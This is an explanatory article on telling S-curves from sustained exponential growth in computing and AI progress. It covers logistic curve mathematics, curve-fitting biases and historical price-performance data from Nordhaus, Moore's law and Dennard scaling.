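# Computing progress: S-curve or sustained growth?

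## What separates an S-curve from sustained growth, and when can data tell them apart?

Computing has become cheaper and more powerful for more than a century, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently improved quickly by several measures. Anyone who projects these trends forward has to choose between an S-curve and sustained growth. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out exponential, then bends as growth slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Sustained growth has no ceiling in the period considered, and is exponential if the percentage gain per period stays the same or superexponential if it rises. Hardly anyone thinks that a physical quantity can grow forever, so the dispute is mostly about when growth will slow. In *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant calls a forecast without the bend an incomplete model that confuses people, and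 another answers that most attempts to date the bend have been far off. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) grants that every exponential ends, but adds that it need not end at the time someone is analysing it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, think the bend in AI progress may already have come.

The argument covers several quantities that people often confuse. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Price-performance is the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Energy per computation falls over time, so forecasters often use its inverse, computations per joule, which grows. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. AI capability has no natural unit, so a common stand-in is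 the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

These quantities need not follow the same curve. Transistors could stop shrinking while training compute kept growing because firms bought more chips. The quantities also grow at different rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for the training compute of leading AI systems between 2010 and 2024, and about seven months for AI capability, measured by the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% probability. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR, if the curve is exponential.

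### The two formulas

An exponential curve has the formula

y = y₀·2^(t/T)

where y₀ is the starting value, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. Whatever the value is today, it is twice as large after a time T and four times as large after 2T. The percentage growth rate never changes. Written as a continuous rate it is r = ln 2/T, or about 0.69/T. A doubling time of two years means growth of 41% a year; a doubling time of four months means growth by a factor of eight a year.

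The most common formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

y = L/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and r is the growth rate at the start. Verhulst developed this model in 1845 for biological populations that limit their own growth. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014) explains that such populations grow almost exponentially until nutrients, space or another critical resource runs short.

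A logistic curve at level y with ceiling L has a percentage growth rate of r(1 − y/L). At 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of its starting rate, r. At half the ceiling it grows at half that rate, and near the ceiling it barely grows. The absolute gain per period is the growth rate times y, or r·y·(1 − y/L). This gain rises while y is small, because a larger base is growing at nearly the full rate, and peaks at the inflection point, y = L/2.

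As the ceiling L goes to infinity, the term y/L vanishes and the logistic becomes the exponential. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) uses this relation to write both models of population growth as a single equation. The relation also makes it hard to prove from data that a trend has no ceiling, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling can match any exponential as closely as one likes over the observed range.

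### What a logarithmic scale shows and hides

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and superexponential growth curves upwards. A logistic curve starts out almost straight and then levels off, so it no longer looks like an S. Its inflection point, t₀, isn't visible either, because the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning and keeps falling through t₀.

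A different curve arises when the logarithm of a quantity follows an S-curve. *Initial cell density encodes proliferative potential in cancer cell populations* (2017) fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of laboratory cell counts. The inflection point then marks the fastest percentage growth rather than the largest absolute gain. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of y climbs along a logistic curve from 0 to 6, so that y goes from 1 to a million. At the inflection point, the logarithm is 3 and y is one thousand. After that, y still grows by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, and its absolute gains keep rising until it reaches roughly 400,000. If y itself followed a logistic curve, it would have only one doubling left after its inflection point. Two forecasters who both say a trend "has passed its inflection point" can therefore disagree about its future growth by a factor of 500,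 if one means the quantity and the other its logarithm.

Superexponential growth can also have a ceiling. Its usual formula is the hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the value becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. A hyperbola may still fit very closely until growth nears some upper bound. If that bound is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the fit can hold over a very large range of capability, though only for a short time.

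### How far an S-curve falls below the exponential it started on

Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve almost coincides with the exponential E = L·e^(r(t−t₀)). In terms of E, the logistic formula reads y = E/(1 + E/L). Multiply both sides by the bracket and rearrange, and the result is

y = E·(1 − y/L)

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it started on by the fraction y/L, the share of its ceiling that it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling, it is 50% below.

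| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of the starting rate | Exponential is higher by a factor of | Doublings left below the ceiling | Distance from the inflection point, in starting doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 | 6.6 | 6.6 before |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 | 3.3 | 3.2 before |
| 25% | 75% | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.6 before |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 after |
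| 90% | 10% | 10 | 0.2 | 3.2 after |

The fourth column gives an easy way to check claims about inflection points. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, t₀, and never passes the ceiling. Anyone who says a quantity on a logistic curve reached its inflection point on a certain day is therefore predicting that it will never double from its value on that day. If the quantity used to double every few months, that prediction can soon be tested.

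The exact rule holds only for the logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) lists several other S-curves, including the Gompertz curve, which rises quickly and approaches its ceiling slowly. Its inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling, which leaves room to grow by a factor of 2.7. The paper also constructs curves that coincide up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights. Still, anyone who predicts many doublings after an early inflection point is assuming an unusually lopsided S-curve and should explain why it applies.

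The time a logistic curve takes to reach its inflection point is easiest to calculate from the ratio y/(L − y), the part of the range already covered divided by the part still to come. This ratio equals e^(r(t−t₀)), so it grows exponentially throughout, with the curve's original doubling time. It is 1 to 99 at 1% of the ceiling and 1 to 1 at the inflection point, which is at 50%. That 99-fold increase takes 6.6 doublings, which is 13 years if the doubling time is two years, as in Moore's law, and 2.2 years if it is four months, close to the recent estimate for AI time horizons. Going from a quarter of the ceiling to half takes 1.6 doublings, a little over three years in the first case and about six months in the second, so a fast trend can still look exponential half a year before its inflection point.

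### Why noisy measurements hide the bend

A logistic curve falls below its starting exponential by a factor of two only at half its ceiling, which is the inflection point. If each measurement may be wrong by a factor of two, a single measurement gives no useful warning before then. Averaging many measurements helps. If a factor of two is one standard deviation and the forecaster knows the starting exponential exactly, she needs about two dozen independent measurements at a quarter of the ceiling before the gap exceeds two standard errors, and more than 170 at a tenth of the ceiling. In practice she has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and the fit can mistake part of the shortfall for a slightly longer doubling time, so she needs even more measurements.

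The measurements are often not independent either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that many reasonable changes to the statistical model would shift METR's results, and that most of these changes lower the recent estimates of the 50% time horizon. Such errors do not average out, because they push the latest points in the same direction. A correction that lowers only the latest points also looks like the start of a plateau.

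A long data series can show that growth is not exactly exponential, ruling out a constant doubling time. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* describes simulated epidemics in which growth was just below exponential: the growth rate declined slightly as cases rose, with no ceiling built into the formula. Over 500 simulations, the fit of a pure exponential worsened quickly as the observed growth phase lengthened. Such a poor fit does not establish an S-curve, since slowly decelerating growth without a ceiling would also produce it.

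### What simulations found about fitted ceilings

To measure the error of fitted ceilings, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), varying the precision of the points and how much of the curve they covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error of the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis repeats the rule in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), but with 95% confidence. This difference matters less than the two conditions, which are hard to satisfy for a technology that is still growing.

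Precision of 10% is hard to achieve. When Modis updated a curve for AIDS victims in the United States ten years later, he found that his old data had since changed by up to 80%. The other condition, that the data cover half of the S-curve, is a bigger problem because it is nearly circular. A forecaster has to know the ceiling already to tell whether the data meet it. Taking the ceiling from the fit introduces a bias that Modis describes in the same article. All fitting programs tend to place the ceiling too low, and noise makes the tendency stronger. To correct for this, Modis runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, an error he considers within the expected range.

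Sandberg and colleagues describe the same bias more precisely. Before the inflection point, the fitted ceiling tends towards about twice the current level, and the fitted inflection point tends towards the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated date of the inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. This bias makes Debecker and Modis's condition for a reliable fit seem to hold when it doesn't, because a fitted ceiling at twice the current level makes the data appear to cover half of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, provided there are grounds to think the slowdown sets in gradually.

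The bias arises because y/L is close to zero early in the curve, so the data carry a lot of information about the growth rate r and almost none about the ceiling L. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated data from the early and middle part of a logistic curve gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, even though the growth was known to be logistic. Data from late in the curve determine the ceiling well but the original growth rate poorly.

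In a small experiment, Sandberg and colleagues tested how well early data can reveal the ceiling of a logistic curve, under conditions that made the task easier than real forecasting. They sampled five noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. However, they began by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer. Someone forecasting progress in chips or AI systems has no such range to start from, and has only one trial rather than 500 to average.

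Assuming a logistic curve may also give false precision. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves on which growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only afterwards. Below that level, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 2 from a ceiling of 5. A logistic fit to such data would still return a ceiling, but it would come from the formula and the noise. Real processes can behave like this. If the first buyers of a technology differ from later ones, sales to the first buyers contain no information about when the later ones will stop buying.

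A visible bend in a growth curve may not show whether growth will stop or only slow. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, including the lockdown. In their equations, a lockdown always bends the curve of infections, but a weak one leads only to a second exponential phase at a lower rate. With data up to 29 March 2020, the model fitted the past well and gave a 26% chance that the measures would stop the growth and a 74% chance that they would only slow it. The peak came around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown. The uncertainty remained when Castro and colleagues replaced the official figures with complete, error-free data generated by the model. An epidemic under lockdown differs from an industry in many ways, but a trend in computing may also bend either because it is approaching a ceiling or because it is settling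 into slower exponential growth.

### Errors in levels and errors in logarithms

Fitting a curve means choosing the parameters that minimize the total error, which is usually calculated by adding up the squared errors of all points. The result depends on whether the errors are in the values themselves (the levels) or in their logarithms. In an invented example, five measurements at equal intervals are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128, so the value quadruples three times and then doubles.

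If a curve misses every one of these points by 25%, the miss in levels is 0.25 at the first point and 32 at the last. After squaring, the last point accounts for 79% of the total error, the last two for almost 99%, and the first for about 0.005%. Minimising this total can therefore make the fit much worse at the early points for a small improvement at the end. In logarithms, a 25% miss is the same size at every point, so each point accounts for exactly a fifth of the total.

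The next table compares three curves. Two are exponentials, one with the smallest error in levels and one with the smallest error in logarithms. The third is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160, which passes exactly through the last three points.

| | Invented data | Exponential fitted in levels | Exponential fitted in logarithms | S-curve with ceiling 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
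| Period 2 | 4 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Period 3 | 16 | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Period 4 | 64 | 55 | 49 | 64 |
| Period 5 | 128 | 130 | 169 | 128 |
| Total squared error in levels | | 181 | about 1,900 | 1.4 |
| Total squared error in base-2 logarithms | | 5.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Forecast for period 6 | | 311 | 588 | 154 |

The exponential fitted in levels comes within 2% of the last point, but only by missing the first by a factor of four. When errors are measured in levels, the S-curve fits by far the best and the exponential fitted in logarithms fits very badly, but that exponential fits best when errors are measured in logarithms. Fitting one curve in levels and the other in logarithms, then comparing their errors on a single scale, therefore largely determines which curve wins. Ge and colleagues made this kind of comparison for AI time horizons and acknowledge that it is unfair.

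When fitted to the same five points on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve still beats the exponential because the last step is smaller than the others, but its ceiling is about 200 instead of 160. The right scale depends on the measurement errors: logarithms if they are roughly a fixed percentage of the value, levels if they are roughly a fixed amount. For quantities that have grown a thousandfold or more, a fixed percentage is usually more plausible, since an error that would be trivial for a recent chip might exceed the capacity of an early one.

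### Fit, penalties and forecasts

A curve's in-sample error is its error on the data used to fit it. A good model needs a low in-sample error, but a low error is weak evidence that the model is right. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so a logistic fitted by the same method can always match the data at least as closely. Its extra parameter lets it follow a real bend in the data, but also lets it follow random noise when there is no bend. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning from Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated series from known growth curves and found that measures of fit alone were a poor guide to which curve had produced the data.

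Statisticians therefore penalize extra parameters. Akaike's information criterion, a widely used score where lower is better, adds 2 for each parameter to a measure of misfit (minus twice the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data). A logistic curve has one more parameter than an exponential, so it must reduce the misfit by more than 2 to get a better score. The Bayesian information criterion replaces the 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is about 2.7 for 15 points.

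A penalty for extra parameters guards against mistaking noise for a bend, but it can also favour an exponential when the truth is an S-curve. Suppose the data stop at a tenth of the ceiling. The S-curve has then fallen at most 10% below an exponential, so the extra parameter improves the fit too little to offset the penalty, and the score favours the exponential. That result correctly describes the data so far, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling or that the ceiling is far off. With a doubling time of four months, the inflection point would be only about 13 months away.

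An out-of-sample test checks a curve against data left out of the fit. One version, leave-one-out cross-validation, removes each observation in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a score of this type to four reasonable curves for AI time horizons. The scores differ by at most about six points, which the analysis treats as an equally good fit, yet the curves diverge strongly in the future. The method can miss this divergence because an observation removed from the middle of a series has neighbours on both sides. Predicting it tests only interpolation, so curves that are similar over the past will score similarly.

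A stricter test, and the relevant one for a forecaster, is to fit each curve to the data up to some date and compare its predictions for later dates with what happened. In the example with five points, a sixth measurement near 150 or near 600 would do more to separate the curves than any refinement of the scores on the first five. This test requires either waiting for new data or checking old forecasts. One success is weak evidence if the rival curves still lie close together over the period tested.

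Until such data arrive, a credible estimate of the ceiling has to come from knowledge of the process. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than the population contains. Alexander notes that before aircraft speed records levelled off, an engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have judged that no country had enough reason to pay for their successor.

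## How fast has computing become cheaper since the nineteenth century?

The cost of computing has a longer record than most technological trends, and it has fallen so far that even rough data can help distinguish an S-curve from sustained growth. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microprocessors. He estimates that the computing power a dollar buys, after inflation, rose by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. It doubled every 3.6 years on average, but about 40 of the 43 doublings came after the mid-1940s.

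### How Nordhaus compared a clerk with a microprocessor

Nordhaus measures a machine's speed relative to a person calculating by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A machine rated 100 is a hundred times as fast as that person. For devices before about 1944, he relies mainly on addition time, because almost all commercial machines could only add. If a machine could not multiply, he assumes that its user multiplied by repeated addition.

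Later machines did more, so he switches to broader ratings. One of them, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The numerator measures how much information a machine handles in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming additions are seven times as common as multiplications. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus uses a similar formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation calibrated on the actual performance of different machines. For recent computers he uses benchmarks, which are sets of standard programs that compile code, play chess or simulate shallow water. He connects the scales through reference machines such as the VAX 11-780, which engineers by convention rate at one million instructions per second and which comes out at about 150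 million times the speed of a person.

Small errors at each link in such a chain could add up to a large one. To check, Nordhaus had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. He put these times directly into Moravec's formula and got 470 billion times the speed of a person, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The 15% gap is negligible here, although the test covers only arithmetic.

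To price a computation, he spreads the cost of a machine over its use, assuming a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% and 2,000 hours of use a year. He adds operating costs and corrects for inflation. A million seconds (278 hours) of hand calculation cost $458 in 2006 dollars. The same work cost about a ten-billionth of a dollar on the median machine of 2000–2006.

### The break of the 1940s

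Nordhaus fits a curve whose growth rate can change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Before 1945, the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. From 1945 to 1955, it fell by 45% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so at 45% price-performance doubled every 1.5 years. A separate test for the most likely date of the break gives 1944, though the data do not clearly distinguish that year from nearby years.

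Nordhaus estimates that computing improved perhaps tenfold from the skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk with one of its adding machines could add a column of figures in a sixth of the usual time. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, compared with the operator's 120. By the 1950s, the median computer in Nordhaus's data was more than 100,000 times as fast as a person. He connects the acceleration with several inventions, including stored programs, vacuum tubes and eventually the transistor.

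Because the break is so large, the average growth rate depends mostly on how much of the flat stretch it includes. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus measured from 1900 and found growth of 30–35% a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years. The doubling time is 3.6 years when measured from 1850 and 1.5 years when measured from 1945. A 20-year forecast would be a 45-fold improvement using the rate since 1850 and an 8,000-fold improvement using the rate since 1945.

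### One exponential or a faster curve?

Others have read much the same history as smooth. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which describes each technology as an S-curve within a longer trend, claims that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trajectory. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came to a similar view in 2006 after building data series covering a hundred years or more for storing, moving and processing information. They measured each function in physical terms and per dollar, for example as storage per unit of volume and storage per dollar. Because they tracked functions instead of devices, punch cards and optical discs belong to the same series.

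*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compares progress in information technology and energy technology. Information technology improved by 19–37% a year, depending on the measure, and energy technology by 3–13%. Koh and Magee describe both trends as exponential. They found no jumps in capability when one technology displaced another, and no clear levelling off.

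A series without jumps can still accelerate, however. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested Koh and Magee's six series for this with the formula

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. The growth rate at level y is β·y^(−λ), so as performance improves, growth speeds up if λ is negative and slows down if λ is positive. If λ is −0.1, each tenfold improvement raises the growth rate by about a quarter. The doubling time then shrinks by 0.07 years every year until it reaches zero, so the curve is a hyperbola.

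Nagy and colleagues also allowed for errors that persist from one observation to the next, since a few unusually good machines in a row could otherwise look like a change in the trend. λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so they rejected the exponential. They argue that if the hyperbola is right, performance must stop following it before the curve reaches infinity.

Nagy and colleagues then tried two other curves. One consists of two exponentials joined at a date chosen by the fitting procedure, which is meant to keep the analyst from choosing segments to suit a preferred story. The other is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. By the Bayesian information criterion, the two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola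 in four. The differences were too small to establish which curve was best. They had good evidence against a constant growth rate but could not tell whether growth had accelerated smoothly or changed pace once.

### Later compilations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) extended Koh and Magee's series for computations per dollar and found that exponential growth had continued. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, later updated), from the research group AI Impacts, compares several such series. In all those measured in instructions per second, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s.

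Progress has been slower for floating-point operations, the arithmetic on fractional numbers that scientific programs and AI systems need, according to the estimate AI Impacts trusts most. That estimate, from a 2008 report on brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is that a tenfold gain takes 7.7 years, with a range of 6.5 to 9.2.

The newest data in the compilation, for 2011–2017, show a further slowdown, to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. The table gives the main rates as doubling times.

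| Series | Period | Rate of improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computing power per dollar | 1850–2006 | 19% a year | 3.6 years |
| | before 1945 | 0.6% a year | about 115 years |
| | 1945–1955 | 45% a year | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 43% a year | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 36% a year | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 22% a year | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 74% a year | 0.9 years |
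| | 1995–2006 | 61% a year | 1.1 years |
| Koh and Magee, six measures of information technology | mostly since the nineteenth century | 19–37% a year | about 2–4 years |
| MIRI, instructions per second per dollar | 48 years before the 1940s | tenfold in 20 years | 6 years |
| | 1940–2014 | tenfold in 5.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per second per dollar | long-run average | tenfold in 5.6 years | 1.7 years |
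| Sandberg and Bostrom, floating-point operations per second per dollar | long-run average | tenfold in 7.7 years | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | tenfold in 10–16 years | 3–5 years |

The agreement among estimates for the decades since 1940 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share sources. AI Impacts points out that Nordhaus, Koh and Magee, and MIRI all draw heavily on data that Moravec collected. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different list, by John McCallum, but Nordhaus's 2007 study also relies on McCallum for many of its machines.

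### How reliable are the series?

The figures from before 1940 are the weakest. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from that period and considers both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, so the prewar growth rate is very uncertain. According to AI Impacts, computing even became more expensive before the 1940s in the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study, while the series that MIRI extended shows a gain of about 250-fold in the preceding 48 years. The size of the break therefore depends on the dataset. Even the fastest prewar estimate, a doubling every six years, is almost four times slower than growth in the same series after 1940.

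Changes in what computers do are harder to correct for. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic importance, but Nordhaus says the data needed to do this don't exist. His index compares additions in 1900 with physics simulations in 2000. He thinks this understates progress, if anything, because a clerk in 1900 could not have done today's tasks at any realistic price. He also leaves out software and networks.

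Even modern benchmarks give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 38% a year and the other by 24%. For 1992–2002, another comparison gave 52% a year on a personal computer benchmark and 62% on his own index, a 2.7-fold difference over the decade. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, had the same problem when comparing prices across eras. Recent prices were often far lower than past trends would have predicted, even though progress had slowed, possibly because the old and new figures used different measures of performance.

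The estimated rate also depends on what counts as the price. In late 2005, a Dell desktop computer cost $809, but its processor cost only $218. The rest paid for drives, ports, software and assembly, which probably got cheaper more slowly. This may be one reason the academic price indexes that Nordhaus cites for personal computers in the 1990s fall by 37–38% a year, while his own index falls by 57.5%.

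Nagy and colleagues kept only record holders, machines that no earlier machine had beaten. This method gives a well-defined series when the data are incomplete, but it can exaggerate acceleration if the database contains more machines for later decades, because the best of 200 machines will usually beat the best of 12. Speed records also depend on budgets. The fastest supercomputer of November 2006 had 131,072 processors, and Nordhaus estimates that a standard IBM supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a personal computer. His own growth rates avoid this problem because he uses all machines with usable data, but they can shift when the mix of machines changes.

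These errors are too small to make a single exponential fit the data. An error of a factor of three, or even ten, in the early data is small compared with a several-trillion-fold gain, and the postwar rate is much higher than the prewar rate in every long series that AI Impacts compares.

### Is there a ceiling anywhere in the record?

The choice between a smooth acceleration and a change of regime is closer, but the evidence favours a change of regime in the 1940s. On a hyperbola or a double exponential, doubling times keep shrinking. In Nordhaus's data they lengthened from 1.5 years after the war to 3.2 years in 1975–1985, then fell to about one year. Nagy and colleagues used data that ended in the mid-2000s, soon after this fast stretch, which made the accelerating curves fit better. Those curves imply even shorter doubling times in 2011–2017, but AI Impacts found that they rose to between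 three and five years. AI Impacts measured performance differently, so this isn't a clean out-of-sample test, but the rise is evidence against a superexponential trend.

Nagy and colleagues did not test for a ceiling. None of their four curves has one, and a positive λ would have meant only that growth slows without stopping. The record does contain stretches that look like a plateau. A forecaster with Nordhaus's data up to 1939 would have seen that costs had hardly moved for decades, and could reasonably have concluded that calculation would not get much cheaper.

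Ceilings estimated by formally fitting a curve also tend to be too low. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, reports an extreme case. A logistic curve fitted to the data behind Gordon Moore's original prediction implies a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the actual figure was about a billion.

The slowdown of 2011–2017 is a better candidate for the approach to a ceiling. If a logistic curve started at a tenfold gain every four years, the rate AI Impacts gives for the previous quarter-century, and averaged a tenfold gain every 12 years during the slowdown, as Grace estimates, it would have had to climb from 29% of its ceiling to 93% in six years. Its annual growth would have dropped from about 50% to 4%. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found no particular sign of slowing within those years, so the period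 looks much more like exponential growth at a lower rate than like the last stretch of a logistic curve.

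## How uneven has progress been since the microprocessor?

The slowdown of 2011–2017 had precedents. Doubling times in Nordhaus's data had ranged from 0.9 to 3.2 years since the Second World War, and individual measures of computing have varied even more. Such unevenness can mean that a growth rate really changed, which counts against a single exponential. It can also mean that different measures of computing diverged, in which case no single curve describes them all. Or the method of measurement may have distorted the figures, which can create a false plateau.

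### Moore's law and its revision

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had doubled about every year since 1959. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) explains why the cost per component is lowest at a certain number. A simple chip costs nearly the same to make however many components it has, so adding components makes each one cheaper. Beyond some point, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and expected 65,000 by 1975.

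In 1975 Moore revised the forecast. Chips had become 20 times larger and components 32 times denser, which together explained a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as layouts that wasted less space. He thought this source was almost exhausted, so he expected the number of components to double only every two years by the end of the decade. He had also switched from counting components on the most economical chip to counting those on the most complex one. His example for 1975 was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which he treated as having about 64,000 components.

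The slowdown Moore predicted in his revision was a shift to slower exponential growth, because one source of progress was running out while the others continued. If it had been the midpoint of a logistic curve, chips would have leveled off at around 130,000 components. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000.

Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. He fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found that the counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of 1985, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Counts then jumped, partly because Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. In 1998 this change raised the Celeron's count from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months.

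This is strong evidence against the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, which Moore never proposed. At that rate, the 2,250 transistors of 1971 would have become about 1.5 billion by 2000, 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years would have produced 52 million. The actual number was only 20% lower, because the irregularities in growth largely cancelled out over the 29 years.

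Tuomi also rejected the claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months, but he made an arithmetic error. He cites an estimate that desktop computer prices fell by 41% a year in 1994–1999, and converts this into a halving time of 24 months, which is the doubling time for *growth* of 41% a year. Prices that fall by 41% a year halve in 16 months, faster than the claim he rejected. Over 1979–1999, prices fell by about 25% a year and halved only every 29 months.

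The futurist Ray Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that the exact doubling time matters less than whether growth is exponential, and that transistor counts are only one part of a longer trend in price-performance. But the doubling time greatly affects forecasts. Over 20 years, doubling every 22 months multiplies a quantity by about 1,900, while doubling every 54 months multiplies it by 22.

### Why processors stopped getting faster so quickly

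Growth in the speed of a single processor has varied more than growth in transistor counts. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson tracked processor speed in their textbook using standard test programs published by SPEC, an industry body. Performance grew by about 25% a year before the mid-1980s and 52% a year afterwards, when better processor designs added to the gains from faster transistors. Another version of the chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, splits the earlier period in two, with growth of 25% a year during the first 25 years of electronic computers and about 35% once microprocessors arrived. The textbook's 2018 edition puts growth at 23% a year in 2003–2011, 12% in 2011–2015 and 3.5% after that.

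None of the simple curves fits the whole history, because the growth rate first rose and then fell. The years since 1986 look more like an S-curve, but not a logistic one. On a logistic curve, at most one doubling remains once the growth rate has fallen by half. Processor speed was growing at half its former rate around 2007, yet it had doubled twice more by 2018.

Much of the gain before 2003 came from clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. The first microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, ran at 740 kilohertz (González, 2018, *Trends in Processor Architecture*). Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, so clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a pace at which doubling takes about 27 years.

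The reason is heat. Until the mid-2000s, chip makers relied on Dennard scaling, a recipe that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974 for shrinking transistors without making the chip hotter. Hennessy (2020) summarises the power that a switching transistor uses as

power = frequency × C × V²

where C is the capacitance, the electric charge that has to move for each volt, and V is the supply voltage. Suppose every dimension shrinks by 30%. A transistor then takes up half the area, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, and twice as many fit on the chip. The capacitance falls by 30%, engineers lower the voltage by 30%, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power becomes 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.5 of what it was. Twice as many transistors at half the power each produce the same heat as before, while the chip can perform up to 2.8 times as many operations per second.

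If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses about as much power as before (1.4 × 0.7 ≈ 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors uses about twice as much power. At the old clock speed, each transistor would use 0.7 times as much power as before, but the chip would still use 40% more.

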